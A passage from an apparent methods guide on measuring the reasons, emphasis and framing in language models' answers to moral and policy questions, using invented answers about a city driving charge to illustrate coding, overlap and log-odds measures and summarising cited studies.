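With only one answer per question, researchers can't tell whether two models differ or whether each model's answers simply vary from run to run. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the same judgement three times, GPT-4.1 gave identical verdicts on 96.1% of posts and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. They also asked 15 times about each of 200 posts. Posts on which a model's verdict varied were about twice as likely to get a different verdict after a small rewording, so repeats also help identify questions where the verdict is sensitive to wording.

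Measuring the reasons in a model's answers takes more repeated runs than measuring its verdicts. In Madur's study of thinking mode, the ethical framework cited in the answers often changed between runs when the verdict did not. Many studies, including those by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, use five runs. That is usually enough to reveal an unstable verdict, but a reason that appears in one answer out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in any of the five.

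Osman and colleagues instead set the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, to zero. This makes the answers easier to reproduce but hides the range users would receive at normal settings. Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence about a model, which affects the statistics discussed under testing.

### Programming interface or consumer product

Researchers usually send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets software connect directly to a model, while most people use a chatbot in a browser or an app. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine tests, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers agreed 96.9% of the time through the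 API and 94.8% through the chatbots.

The widest gap between the chatbot and the API was on the test most relevant to moral verdicts. The test pairs each post from the Reddit forum described above with a version that reverses the moral roles, to see whether a model sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse through the chatbot because it sided with both narrators much more often. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' system prompts to the API requests made repeated answers about as variable as the chatbots' were, but barely narrowed the accuracy gap. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes used the same version of each model, and they did not study reasons.

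*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that a chatbot may also draw on earlier chats, and that researchers using the API cannot fully reproduce its settings. Those earlier chats could have a large effect on stance. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues described the user as liberal rather than conservative, answers moved by 0.61 to 1.48 points on their five-point scale, depending on the model. A Princeton audit, discussed later under slant, examines chatbots through users' own accounts.

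The API is therefore better for comparing models under controlled conditions, and the chatbot is better for supporting claims about what users see. With either, the researcher should question both models over the same period. As *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes, companies often update a model without announcing it, so even a named model can change during a study. Wang and colleagues submitted matching prompts within seconds of each other, in new chats with memory switched off.

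### Which answers to compare

Even carefully collected answers can mislead if a researcher keeps only those with a particular verdict. Suppose, in another invented case, that the city puts ten proposals to the models that wrote Answers A and B. Model A supports nine. Model B supports only five, all among those nine and including the driving charge. A researcher who pools every "support" answer gets nine from A and five from B, but four of A's answers concern proposals that B opposes.

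Suppose those four proposals are about road safety, and Model A mentions safety in all four answers. On the five proposals that both models support, each model mentions safety once.

| "Support" answers that mention safety | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All "support" answers pooled | 5 of 9 (56%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| The five shared proposals | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Model A appears to emphasize safety far more than Model B in the pooled figures only because Model B has no "support" answers on the four safety proposals. This is the selection problem in same-verdict comparisons. The remedy is to compare answers only on the five proposals that both models support, and to report that four others were excluded because the verdicts differed. Both models oppose the tenth proposal, which belongs in a separate comparison of "oppose" answers, though one proposal provides little evidence.

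The result applies only to those five proposals. They may be the least controversial of the ten, with familiar arguments that any model would repeat, so the models' reasons could differ more on the other five. A different protocol might also select a different five, because verdicts change easily. A researcher who needs all ten could ask both models to argue for every proposal, but this would measure the reasons a model can give when asked, which may not be the ones it normally offers.

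If Model B supports the driving charge in only three of five repeated runs, keeping those three and discarding the other two makes its support look firmer than it is. The researcher should choose a rule before reading the reasons, such as keeping a proposal only when each model gives the same verdict in at least four of five runs, and then check whether a looser rule changes the result.

Discarding inconsistent answers is also a form of selection. Few neutral or unsure stances passed the WorldPOLL rules, so nearly all the remaining stances are support or opposition. This makes the models look more opinionated than their full set of answers would.

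Refusals can have a similar effect. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, Gemma 4 31B refused every question about prostitution, so its averages cover fewer topics than most other models' do. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more often failed to answer when the user was described as conservative, so they left it out of that analysis. For the other models, they repeated the comparison using only questions answered for users of every ideology, and the effect of ideology remained.

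### What to record

Someone who wants to repeat the collection will need:

- the full list of questions, where they came from and every wording used
- the complete prompts, including any system prompt, and whether the verdict came before or after the reasons
- the exact model identifiers, the dates, and whether access was through the API or a chatbot, with the chatbot's subscription, memory and search settings
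- the temperature, thinking mode, length limit and actual word counts
- the number of repeats and every answer, including refusals and retries
- the method for labelling verdicts and its accuracy against human readers
- the rule for keeping questions, with the number dropped for differing verdicts, inconsistency or refusal

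## Coding the reasons an answer gives

To compare the reasons given in two sets of "support" answers to the same question, a researcher has to decide which sentences give a reason and which reasons count as the same. Social scientists call this coding. The researcher can write a list of possible reasons first and check each answer against it, or group similar passages and see which reasons recur. The two procedures miss different things, and both require deciding how broad a "reason" should be.

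### Coding against a fixed list

For the driving charge, the list might contain the five reasons in the two invented answers (cleaner air, child health, fairness to non-drivers, shorter journeys and money for buses) and two that neither mentions, harm to shops and the cost to poorer drivers. Each entry needs a definition and an example. The researcher also needs a rule for what counts as giving a reason, so that "Clean air matters more than the convenience of driving to the door" counts and "it should start now" doesn't. Coders then mark every listed reason that an answer gives. A second coder codes a sample separately, and where the two disagree, the researcher tightens the definitions before coding the rest.

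A fixed list of reasons suits trolley problems because the same few considerations keep coming up. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, wrote 640 trolley problems in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can spare only one of two groups. After reading roughly 100 answers, they listed 16 reasons. Eight are consequentialist: they judge an action by its results, such as saving the most lives or sparing whoever has longest to live. The other eight are deontological, such as treating everyone equally, obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. An LLM judge then assigned one or more of the 16 reasons to each answer, and it agreed fairly well with manual coding on a sample.

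The researchers scored each model from −1 to +1 by subtracting the deontological share of its reasons from the consequentialist share. Every model's reasons were more deontological when the two groups were the same size than when one was larger. Scores also varied by subject, averaging +0.36 for dilemmas about age and −0.14 for dilemmas about gender when models reasoned before choosing. A model's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of dilemmas, and including more about age would have made the same models look more consequentialist.

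A fixed list misses any reason that isn't on it. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had seven models judge more than 10,000 posts from the Reddit forum they used again in their study of protocols. They coded the explanations for six themes: fairness, feelings, harm, honesty, obligations in relationships, and social norms. In one post, the writer had refused to buy emergency contraception for a sister with social anxiety. PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku both judged the writer not to be at fault. PaLM 2's explanation was that the sister was an adult and the writer didn't owe her the favour. Claude Haiku's explanation included this reason, but focused mostly on how buying it herself would make the sister more confident and independent. That reason has no obvious place among the six themes, so a coder might well record only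 obligations for both models.

The researchers took the themes from earlier research on the posts and trained their classifiers on posts too. They then applied the classifiers to explanations of verdicts, which are a different kind of text, and checked only about 100 of the predictions by eye.

An "other" category helps only if coders use it. In *Why2Speak* (2026), GPT-5 assigned one of five types to the stated reasons in each of 120 texts, while one of two human coders saw no clear type in seven of them. The two human coders chose the same type only 38.3% of the time, so the types may have been hard to tell apart.

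A researcher can miss fewer reasons by building the list from the answers. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, did this for 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They compared people's replies with answers from ten models, collecting as many model judgements of each dilemma as human ones. Software extracted 3,783 different value expressions from the explanations, many as narrow as "emotional well-being of your brother", and sorted them into 73 groups. The groups were not very coherent, so GPT-4o-mini relabelled them and five people merged and corrected the result. Four of the five arrived at the same 60 values.

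People and models shared nine of their ten most common values. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while the people's top ten made up 35.2%. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the people's.

The gap was smaller within single dilemmas. On a measure of variety where 0 means every mention concerns one value and 1 means mentions are spread evenly over all values, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. The most likely explanation is that the values people mention change more from one dilemma to the next, while models return to the same few. However, Russo and colleagues did not restrict the comparison to matching verdicts, and the models' verdicts differed considerably from people's. Each human reply also came from a different person, so some extra variety is unsurprising.

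### Discovering recurring reasons

The tropes method starts without a list. Wright, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Tropes*, collected 156,240 answers from six open models to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. They used 420 versions of the prompt, which varied the instructions and told the model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone on the far left or someone aged 81. A trope, in their sense, is a justification that recurs across many answers. They looked for tropes in the roughly 70,000 open-ended answers, in five steps:

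1. For each proposition, separate the answers that agree from those that disagree.
2. Split the answers into sentences and convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that software calculates so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Group sentences whose embeddings are close together. Discard sentences that fit no group, groups of fewer than ten sentences, and any group that takes in more than half of the sentences.
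4. Label each group with the sentence nearest its centre, and use a language model to remove groups that give no reason, such as "I agree with the proposition".
5. Credit the trope to every answer with a sentence in the group.

The analysis produced 584 tropes, such as the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. Most tropes appeared in the answers of at least two models, and models with a common origin, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, tended to share more of them.

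Wright and colleagues conclude that models give similar justifications even when their stances differ, but their method can't quite show this because it separates the two sides before grouping answers into tropes. Each trope therefore belongs to one side of one proposition, and the method can't detect the same reason under opposite verdicts. They did find that 32 tropes on social questions appeared whether the model was playing someone on the left, on the right or in the mainstream, although these personas chose very different options in the multiple-choice version. The separation is useful for comparing answers with the same verdict, since any trope that two models share comes from answers on the same side. But two models that take opposite sides can't share a trope on that proposition, so a low overlap across the whole questionnaire may partly reflect different verdicts.

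The main drawback of this method is that it drops rare reasons. Step 3 removed 95% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% ended up in a trope. Much of the removed text was probably filler, but the step also removed any reason that appeared in only nine sentences, because the minimum was ten. If two models each answered the driving question five times and never spent more than one sentence on a reason, a reason would have to appear in all ten answers to be kept, unless the researcher lowered the minimum.

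The method also puts each sentence in at most one group. Answer A's last sentence is about fairness, noise and fumes, but it would count towards at most one of them.

Embedding similarity is only a rough guide to whether two reasons are the same. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) treated two moral considerations as a possible match if their similarity was above 0.70. They warn that pairs above this threshold can differ in substance and pairs below it can express the same concern, so they also had a language model compare the full texts. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their groups are sensitive to the settings and difficult to evaluate.

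Later studies have kept the same idea but changed the steps. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) grouped 1,976 explanations that models gave for their answers to psychological questionnaires. Before grouping them, the researchers deleted stock phrases about the limitations of language models, which could have made unrelated explanations look alike. An expert with a background in psychology then read each group.

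In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared arguments in pairs instead of grouping sentences. A language model extracted the main and supporting arguments from each essay, then judged how much each pair of arguments overlapped. Pairwise comparison needs no minimum number of sentences, so a reason that appears only once still counts. The researchers applied the method to essays by invited contributors to *New York Times* debates and to essays by five models on the same questions.

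Sixteen debates had human and model essays that made the same main argument, which allowed an even stricter comparison than matching essays by verdict. In these essays, 9.1% of the models' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the human writers'. An argument counted as unique if no other argument in an equal-sized sample from the same group substantially overlapped with it. People tended to cite a particular case or measure, such as bicycle lanes with a physical barrier, while models more often used general principles.

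This is better evidence than Russo and colleagues' comparison for the claim that models draw on a narrower range of reasons than people do for the same position. But the human figure may be unusually high, because an editor assembling a debate presumably looks for contributors with different things to say.

For the driving charge, it makes sense to combine the procedures. The researcher can list and define the reasons found in a third of the answers, including reasons that appear only once, and then code the remaining answers against that list. If many reasons in the remaining answers end up under "other", the list needs more work.

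### Overlap between two sets of reasons

Once each answer has become a set of codes, the simplest comparison is Jaccard overlap, shared reasons divided by all the reasons given:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Answers A and B both give cleaner air as a reason. Together they give five different reasons, so their overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The two reasons on the list that neither answer gives don't affect the overlap.

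That 0.2 depends on how finely the researcher divided the reasons. The table codes the same two texts in five ways.

| Categories | Answer A | Answer B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air split into present pollution and expected improvement | present pollution, child health, fairness | expected improvement, shorter journeys, money for buses | 0/6 = 0 |
| The original five | cleaner air, child health, fairness | cleaner air, shorter journeys, money for buses | 1/5 = 0.2 |
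| Cleaner air and child health merged | health, fairness | health, shorter journeys, money for buses | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Journeys and buses merged as well | health, fairness | health, transport | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Only consequences and fairness | consequences, fairness | consequences | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The overlap rises from zero to a half even though neither answer has changed. Researchers still face this choice when they derive the list of reasons from the answers themselves. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), the instructions for a language model that merges free-text reasons include a target number of themes, set by the researcher, and the direction to "be aggressive about merging". An overlap figure therefore means little unless it is compared with others from the same list, such as the overlap between two runs of one model.

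Broad categories are tempting because coders agree on them more easily. For *Argument Collapse*, two of the researchers labelled pairs of arguments on a four-step scale of overlap. Their agreement was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the four steps to two raised it to 0.80.

But broad categories can discard useful detail. Russo and colleagues tried to bring models' verdicts closer to people's by giving the models samples of the values people cite on each topic. When they used a set of 60 values, the average gap between the share of people and the share of model answers calling an action acceptable fell from 22 percentage points to 8. When they grouped the 60 values into six broad moral foundations, such as care, fairness and loyalty, the method did no better than the alternatives they had already tried.

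Jaccard overlap can also be computed on words, and the two uses are easy to confuse. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compared the justifications that different models gave for scoring the same text. The average word overlap was 0.15 to 0.31, depending on what the models were scoring. Embedding similarity, which can pick up shared meaning in different words, was higher, at 0.41 to 0.73. In the two invented answers, the sentences that introduce air quality ("Car exhaust is the main pollutant in those streets" and "Transport researchers expect it to make the air in the centre cleaner") share only the words "the" and "in". Their word overlap is 2/18, or 0.11, even though the original list treats them as the same reason.

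### Profiles of many answers

Overlap ignores how often a model gives each reason. If the researcher pools 50 answers from each model, a reason that appears once counts as much as one that appears in all 50. Category shares keep the frequencies. The share of reason *r* in a group of answers *G* is the number of times the group gives that reason, divided by the number of times it gives any reason on the list:

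P_G(r) = n_G(r) / Σ n_G(r′)

Here Σ means adding up over every reason r′ on the list. The shares sum to 1 and form a profile. To compare the profiles of two groups, *G* and *H*, over a list of *k* reasons, Machidon and colleagues used the mean absolute deviation, which is the average gap between the two shares:

D(G, H) = (1/k) Σ |P_G(r) − P_H(r)|

In Answer A, cleaner air, child health and fairness each have a share of 1/3. In Answer B, cleaner air, shorter journeys and money for buses each have a share of 1/3. The gap between the answers is 0 for cleaner air and 1/3 for each of the other four reasons. The gaps add up to 4/3, and dividing by the five reasons gives a deviation of 0.27.

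Because the deviation is divided by the length of the list, it falls when the list includes reasons that neither answer gives. Adding the two unused reasons lowers it to 0.19, and on a list of 60 it would be 0.02, although the answers are no more alike. Merging categories can raise it. With only consequences and fairness on the list, two of Answer A's three reasons are consequences, as are all of Answer B's, so both gaps are 1/3 and the deviation rises to 0.33. The overlap in the table also rises, which indicates that the answers are more alike, while the higher deviation indicates that they are less alike.

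The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps, avoids both problems. It is 0.67 for the original list and remains 0.67 however many unused reasons the researcher adds. It falls to 0.33 when only consequences and fairness remain. It ranges from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for profiles with no reasons in common. Researchers who report a mean absolute deviation should at least give the number of categories.

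Two models can have the same profile even if their answers never share a reason on the same question. Suppose one model's answers support the driving charge because of health and a new tram line because of cost, while another's support both with the reasons swapped. Their profiles are identical, but their overlap on each question is 0. Researchers should calculate overlap question by question and use profiles to describe which reasons tend to appear in each model's answers across the whole set.

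### The objection that stated reasons may not drive the verdict

None of these measures shows whether a model supported the charge because of the reasons it gave. It might have reached its answer in some other way and then written a plausible case for it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

Samway and colleagues tested whether the order of reasons and verdict matters. Models either reasoned step by step and then chose whom to save, or chose first and then explained. On the paper's scale from −1 to +1, reasoning written before the choice averaged 0.05 (about 53% consequentialist reasons), and explanations written afterwards averaged 0.23 (about 62%). According to the paper's abstract, reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontological principles, but the average across all the models was close to even.

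The researchers suggest that a model which has to choose at once relies on associations from its training and then justifies the choice on consequentialist grounds. But the choices also changed. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first, so the two sets of reasons partly defend different decisions. It is still hard to attribute the shift towards deontological reasons when models reasoned first to the changed choices, because saving more people should lead to more talk of numbers. Comparing only dilemmas where the choice stayed the same would be more convincing.

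How often models saved the larger group also correlated more strongly with the reasons they wrote before choosing than with those they wrote afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning written first is more faithful, but accept that they can't establish causes. The correlation is across whole models, so it doesn't show that the reasons in any particular answer led to its choice. A model can also write reasoning that leads up to a choice it would have made anyway. In a study of the driving charge, both models should therefore give their reasons and verdict in the same order.

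Kasat and colleagues studied 13 models and found that justifications from the top of Kohlberg's scale of moral development did not always fit the actions the models chose. The fit was worst for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, though the association between justification and action across all the models was still 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without reasoning like them. They present it as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Assigning stages to actions is doubtful, and they did not check the LLM judges' stages against human coding. They also concede that the highest stages closely resemble the answers that training rewards, so high scores might reflect the scale more than the models.

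One case in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) supports the objection more strongly. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men, although the principle it had cited would have kept the car on course.

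### What stated reasons are evidence of

Users read the stated reasons regardless of what produced the verdict, so the objection does not affect claims about what models tell people. Showing why a model supports the charge requires more evidence.

Stated reasons also help predict what a model will do next. Mayne and colleagues gave 18 models short descriptions, for example of a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

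gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% across models, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information specific to the model that wrote them, beyond a plausible case for the answer.

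However, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors, so a single explanation is weak evidence. Most of the tests involved predictions such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will resign, and the new case differed from the old one in at most two features. Explanations of views on public policy might be more or less informative. For the driving charge, a city with only electric cars would be the same kind of test case.

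A missing reason is harder to interpret than a stated one. Zhu and Lazar used moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the considerations that a good analysis should include. Three leading models scored 68% to 72% against these lists when they analysed the dilemmas in open answers, but captured 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points when they wrote their own lists. The models could evidently identify some considerations that they had left out of their answers.

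Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the automated judge could score long lists too highly. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, scored 86% on its lists, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 84%. Even so, Answer B's omission of children is not evidence that its model hasn't learned about the harm to them. The researcher can test this by asking each model, in a separate conversation, to list every consideration for and against the charge. If both lists mention children's health but only one model mentions it when asked for a view, the models differ in which reasons they give, and probably not in which ones they have learned.

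## Measuring what an answer emphasises

Two answers can give the same reasons and still leave a reader with different ideas of what matters. One might spend three sentences on how the driving charge would clean the air and mention buses in passing, while another does the reverse. Coding the reasons would produce the same list for both and miss the difference in emphasis. A researcher can measure much of that difference by counting.

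### Counts that need no judge

The most direct measure of emphasis is the share of an answer's words devoted to each aspect. The researcher assigns every sentence to an aspect, using the codes for reasons, and counts the words for each aspect, without having to score how prominent it is.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 14 words (22%) | 11 words (26%) |
| Cleaner air | 21 words (33%) | 12 words (28%) |
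| Child health | 13 words (21%) | none |
| Fairness to non-drivers | 15 words (24%) | none |
| Shorter journeys | none | 9 words (21%) |
| Money for buses | none | 11 words (26%) |
| Total | 63 words | 43 words |

Answer A has 21 words on cleaner air and Answer B has 12, but Answer A is also longer, so their shares of words on the topic differ by only five points. The gap is nearly three times as wide when measured in sentences, at 40% against 25%, because Answer A's two sentences on air are fairly short.

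Answer A's last sentence mentions fumes, so it could count towards cleaner air as well as fairness. The share for cleaner air would then rise from 33% to 57%, and the shares would add up to more than 100%. The researcher can assign each sentence to its main aspect or to several, as long as he or she treats both models' answers the same way.

The share of words given to each side works the same way. In Answer A, 11% of the words are about a specific drawback of the charge, "the convenience of driving to the door". Answer B names no drawback, though "on balance" hints that there are some. By this count Answer A is more balanced, even though it is blunter. That is misleading, because it mentions convenience only to dismiss it. It helps to record whether an answer accepts the other side's point as well as how many words it gives that point.

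Order is easy to record but harder to interpret. Both answers state the verdict first and give cleaner air as their first reason, so their order differs only from the second reason on. Over many answers, a researcher can report how often each aspect comes first among the reasons. An aspect's average position is less reliable because it leaves out answers that don't mention the aspect. If a model mentioned buses in only one answer out of fifty, but gave them as the first reason there, their average position would make them look like the top priority.

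The people and organisations in an answer are another sign of emphasis. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, had four models write headlines for and against positions on 11 topics in five languages. For each topic and side, they calculated the prominence of every named person, place or organisation:

prominence = mentions of this entity / mentions of all entities

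Calculating the measure separately for each side keeps a difference in stance from being mistaken for a difference in emphasis. But the figures describe only what the models write when told which side to take.

Answers A and B contain no proper names, so software that looks for names would find nothing. Counting references to groups of people by hand is more informative. Excluding the city itself, Answer A refers to people five times. Three of those references are to drivers (including the "other people" whose driving damages lungs), so drivers have a prominence of 0.6. Answer B refers once each to transport researchers, delivery firms and council officials. The researcher should also note each group's role, because the people in Answer A cause or suffer harm, while those in Answer B give opinions.

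Measuring omissions requires a checklist of reasons an answer could give. Between them, the two answers give every reason on the coding list except its only two drawbacks, harm to shops and the cost to poorer drivers. To catch omissions that the answers share, the researcher has to draw part of the checklist from other sources, such as a public consultation or opponents' leaflets. As with counts of reasons, the answers should be of similar length.

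### Words that distinguish two sets of answers

These counts cover only the aspects and people that somebody thought to look for. The weighted log-odds method needs no predefined list to find the words that distinguish two sets of texts. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn introduced it in *Fightin' Words* (2008) to compare the language of Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate.

Simpler rankings favour words that are either very rare or very common. Ranking words by the ratio of their frequencies puts rare words on top, because a word that one model used three times and the other never used has an infinite ratio. Ranking by the difference in frequency favours very common words such as "the". To correct for this, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn add imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets of answers before comparing them. These additions are called a Dirichlet prior, after the probability distribution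 behind the calculation. The researcher usually makes them proportional to how common each word is in a larger collection, such as the models' answers to many other questions.

Suppose that a word *w* occurs y_A(w) times among the n_A words in set A, and that the researcher adds a(w) imaginary occurrences of it, out of a₀ imaginary words in total. The odds of the word in set A are then:

odds_A(w) = (y_A(w) + a(w)) / (n_A + a₀ − y_A(w) − a(w))

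The odds in set B have the same form. The log-odds ratio compares the two:

δ(w) = ln odds_A(w) − ln odds_B(w)

A positive value means that the word is more typical of set A. The last step divides this ratio by an estimate of its uncertainty, which is large for rare words:

z(w) = δ(w) / √(1/(y_A(w) + a(w)) + 1/(y_B(w) + a(w)))

In an invented example, we take 50 answers from each model that support the driving charge. Model A's answers total 3,000 words and Model B's total 2,000. We add 500 imaginary words to each set.

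| Word | Model A | Model B | Imaginary occurrences | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| children | 24 | 4 | 1 | 1.28 | 2.61 |
| lungs | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 3.10 | 0.96 |
| the | 180 | 110 | 30 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

"Lungs" has the highest ratio, but three occurrences are too few to rely on. "Children" has the highest z, so it would come first in the list of words typical of Model A.

This comparison should also be between answers with the same verdict, or the list may fill up with words such as "oppose". The method also picks up habits of style, such as starting with "I think". It treats each word separately, so "children" could come from sentences about asthma or about road accidents, and the researcher has to reread the answers to find out which. With thousands of words in the comparison, some will have a high z by chance.

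### Frames that apply to any issue

The words that distinguish answers about a driving charge are of little use for describing answers about immigration. To find out whether a model stresses cost across many issues, a researcher needs categories that fit all of them. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, proposed 14 such categories, which they call frame dimensions:

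- economics (costs and financial benefits)
- capacity and resources (whether there is enough staff, space or money)
- morality (religious or ethical duty)
- fairness and equality (who is treated better or worse than whom)
- constitutionality and jurisprudence (legal rights and the powers of government)
- policy prescription and evaluation (what should be done and whether it works)
- law and order, crime and justice (lawbreaking, policing and punishment)
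- security and defence (protection against threats)
- health and safety (illness, medical care and accidents)
- quality of life (happiness and community life)
- cultural identity (a group's customs and values)
- public opinion (polls and general attitudes)
- politics (parties, lobbying and deal-making)
- external regulation and reputation (relations with other countries or states)

There is also an "other" category. Researchers can place arguments particular to an issue under these headings. For example, the argument that innocent people may be executed belongs under fairness and equality.

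Coders highlight each passage that suggests a frame and then choose one primary frame for the whole text. When Boydstun and colleagues used this method on thousands of American news stories about smoking, immigration and same-sex marriage, "other" was the primary frame in at most 1.5% of stories on any issue. At least one coder labelled a passage "other" in 6% to 9.8% of stories, so the list of frames covers main frames better than minor ones. Some results were unexpected, such as the finding that health did not dominate the coverage of smoking.

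Texts with the same frame can take opposite sides. "The charge would pay for buses" and "the charge would ruin shops" are both economic, so Boydstun and colleagues code the tone of each text separately from its frame.

The detailed rules in the updated *Policy Frames Codebook* (Boydstun, Card and colleagues, 2020) put the health effects of polluted air under health and safety, and discussion of what should be done under policy. The table applies these rules to the invented answers and counts delivery firms' journeys and the charge's income as economic.

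| Frame | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | 34 words (54%) | 12 words (28%) |
| Fairness and equality | 15 words (24%) | none |
| Economics | none | 20 words (47%) |
| Policy (the verdict) | 14 words (22%) | 11 words (26%) |

The primary frame appears to be health in Answer A and economics in Answer B. But the codebook lists mobility and the ease of daily routines under quality of life, so a coder could reasonably put the shorter journeys there instead. Answer B would then have 12 words on health, 11 on economics and 9 on quality of life, making health the primary frame of both answers by word count. However, the codebook defines the primary frame as the one most likely to stick in the audience's mind, which is usually but not always the most frequent.

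### Stance and framing as two levels

Bang and colleagues, whose study of headlines came up earlier, provide an early example of measuring a model's stance first and its framing second. On each of ten issues, each of the eleven models wrote 1,000 headlines without being told to take a side. The headlines it wrote for and against on request served as anchors. For each ordinary headline, software used embeddings to find the most similar anchor on each side. The stance score is the difference between the two averages:

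stance score = average similarity to the nearest "for" anchor − average similarity to the nearest "against" anchor

A positive score means support, a negative score means opposition, and a difference that was not statistically significant counted as neutral. The published scores are unsigned percentages, so the larger Llama 2 model's score of 23 on same-sex marriage is a difference in similarity of 0.23. Only 12 of the 110 combinations of model and issue were neutral.

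The second level covers content and style. For content, GPT-3.5 assigned each headline to one or more of the policy frames, and other software found the names each model mentioned most often. For style, a classifier trained on news text classified the headlines as positive, negative or neutral towards the people and things they mentioned, and another looked for biased wording.

Models that took the same side stressed different details. Both Llama 2 models and the larger Yi model supported same-sex marriage, but the smaller Llama mentioned the Supreme Court nearly twice as often as the average model, and Yi mentioned it far less often than average. Frames varied less than the names mentioned. Four models compared on this topic had broadly similar frame profiles, which differed most on fairness and equality, so general frames may be too coarse to distinguish answers that agree.

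The two levels are not fully independent. One of the "for" anchors is "Same-Sex Couples Finally Have the Freedom to Marry". A headline reporting that a court had legalised such marriages would be close to this anchor even if it expressed no approval, so a model that wrote more about legalisation would probably score as more supportive. This may partly explain why the larger Llama 2 model had both a higher stance score and more headlines about legalisation. Style also overlaps with stance, since a model that supports same-sex marriage is likely to write negatively about bans on it.

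Counting names also gives false statements the same weight as true ones. Jais, a bilingual Arabic and English model, wrote several headlines falsely announcing that the United Arab Emirates had legalised same-sex marriage. The country then showed up as something that Jais emphasised and other models did not.

Headlines also have little room for a second reason, and the models wrote them ten at a time, which probably made the subjects within each batch more varied. Bang and colleagues report no human check of GPT-3.5's frame labels. Their design is still useful for studying longer answers from current models.

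### Whether a summary is framed at all

A summary should report an article's content without adding a slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) introduces FIFO, a benchmark that measures how often language models add an interpretation when they summarise. In one example, a person's summary of a BBC article reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. A model summarising the same article wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

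FIFO contains 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, ranging from small summarisation programs to GPT-4 and Claude. Three GPT models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert in linguistics labelled 320 of the summaries, consulting a second expert when in doubt, and agreement with the models' majority vote was 0.616, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels but also considered 16.3% of the "not framed" summaries to be framed. Pastorino and Moosavi used these figures to correct each system's rate:

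corrected rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

If the models labelled 40% of one system's summaries as framed and 60% of another's, the corrected rates would be 41% and 53%. The correction shrinks the gap from 20 points to 12 and limits every system's corrected rate to between 16% and 78%.

The correction assumes that a label is equally likely to be right for every system and topic. But where framing is rare, a larger share of the "framed" labels will be wrong, so the corrected rates are probably too high for the least framed topics and too low for the most framed. The true differences between topics could therefore be larger than the published ones.

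By these estimates, people framed 31% of their summaries of health and science news and about 53% of their summaries of political news. Larger models often exceeded the human rates, and nearly all of them did for political news. Systems trained on the human summaries in the collection had rates between 8 and 19 percentage points lower than their untrained versions.

Length may explain some of the excess in framing over human writers. The human summaries are single sentences, while the texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83. But length correlated only weakly with framing (0.19), so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

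FIFO doesn't identify which frame a summary uses. Answers A and B both argue for the charge, so both would presumably count as framed, and the benchmark could not distinguish them. It is better suited to texts that are supposed to be neutral.

### How an answer addresses its reader

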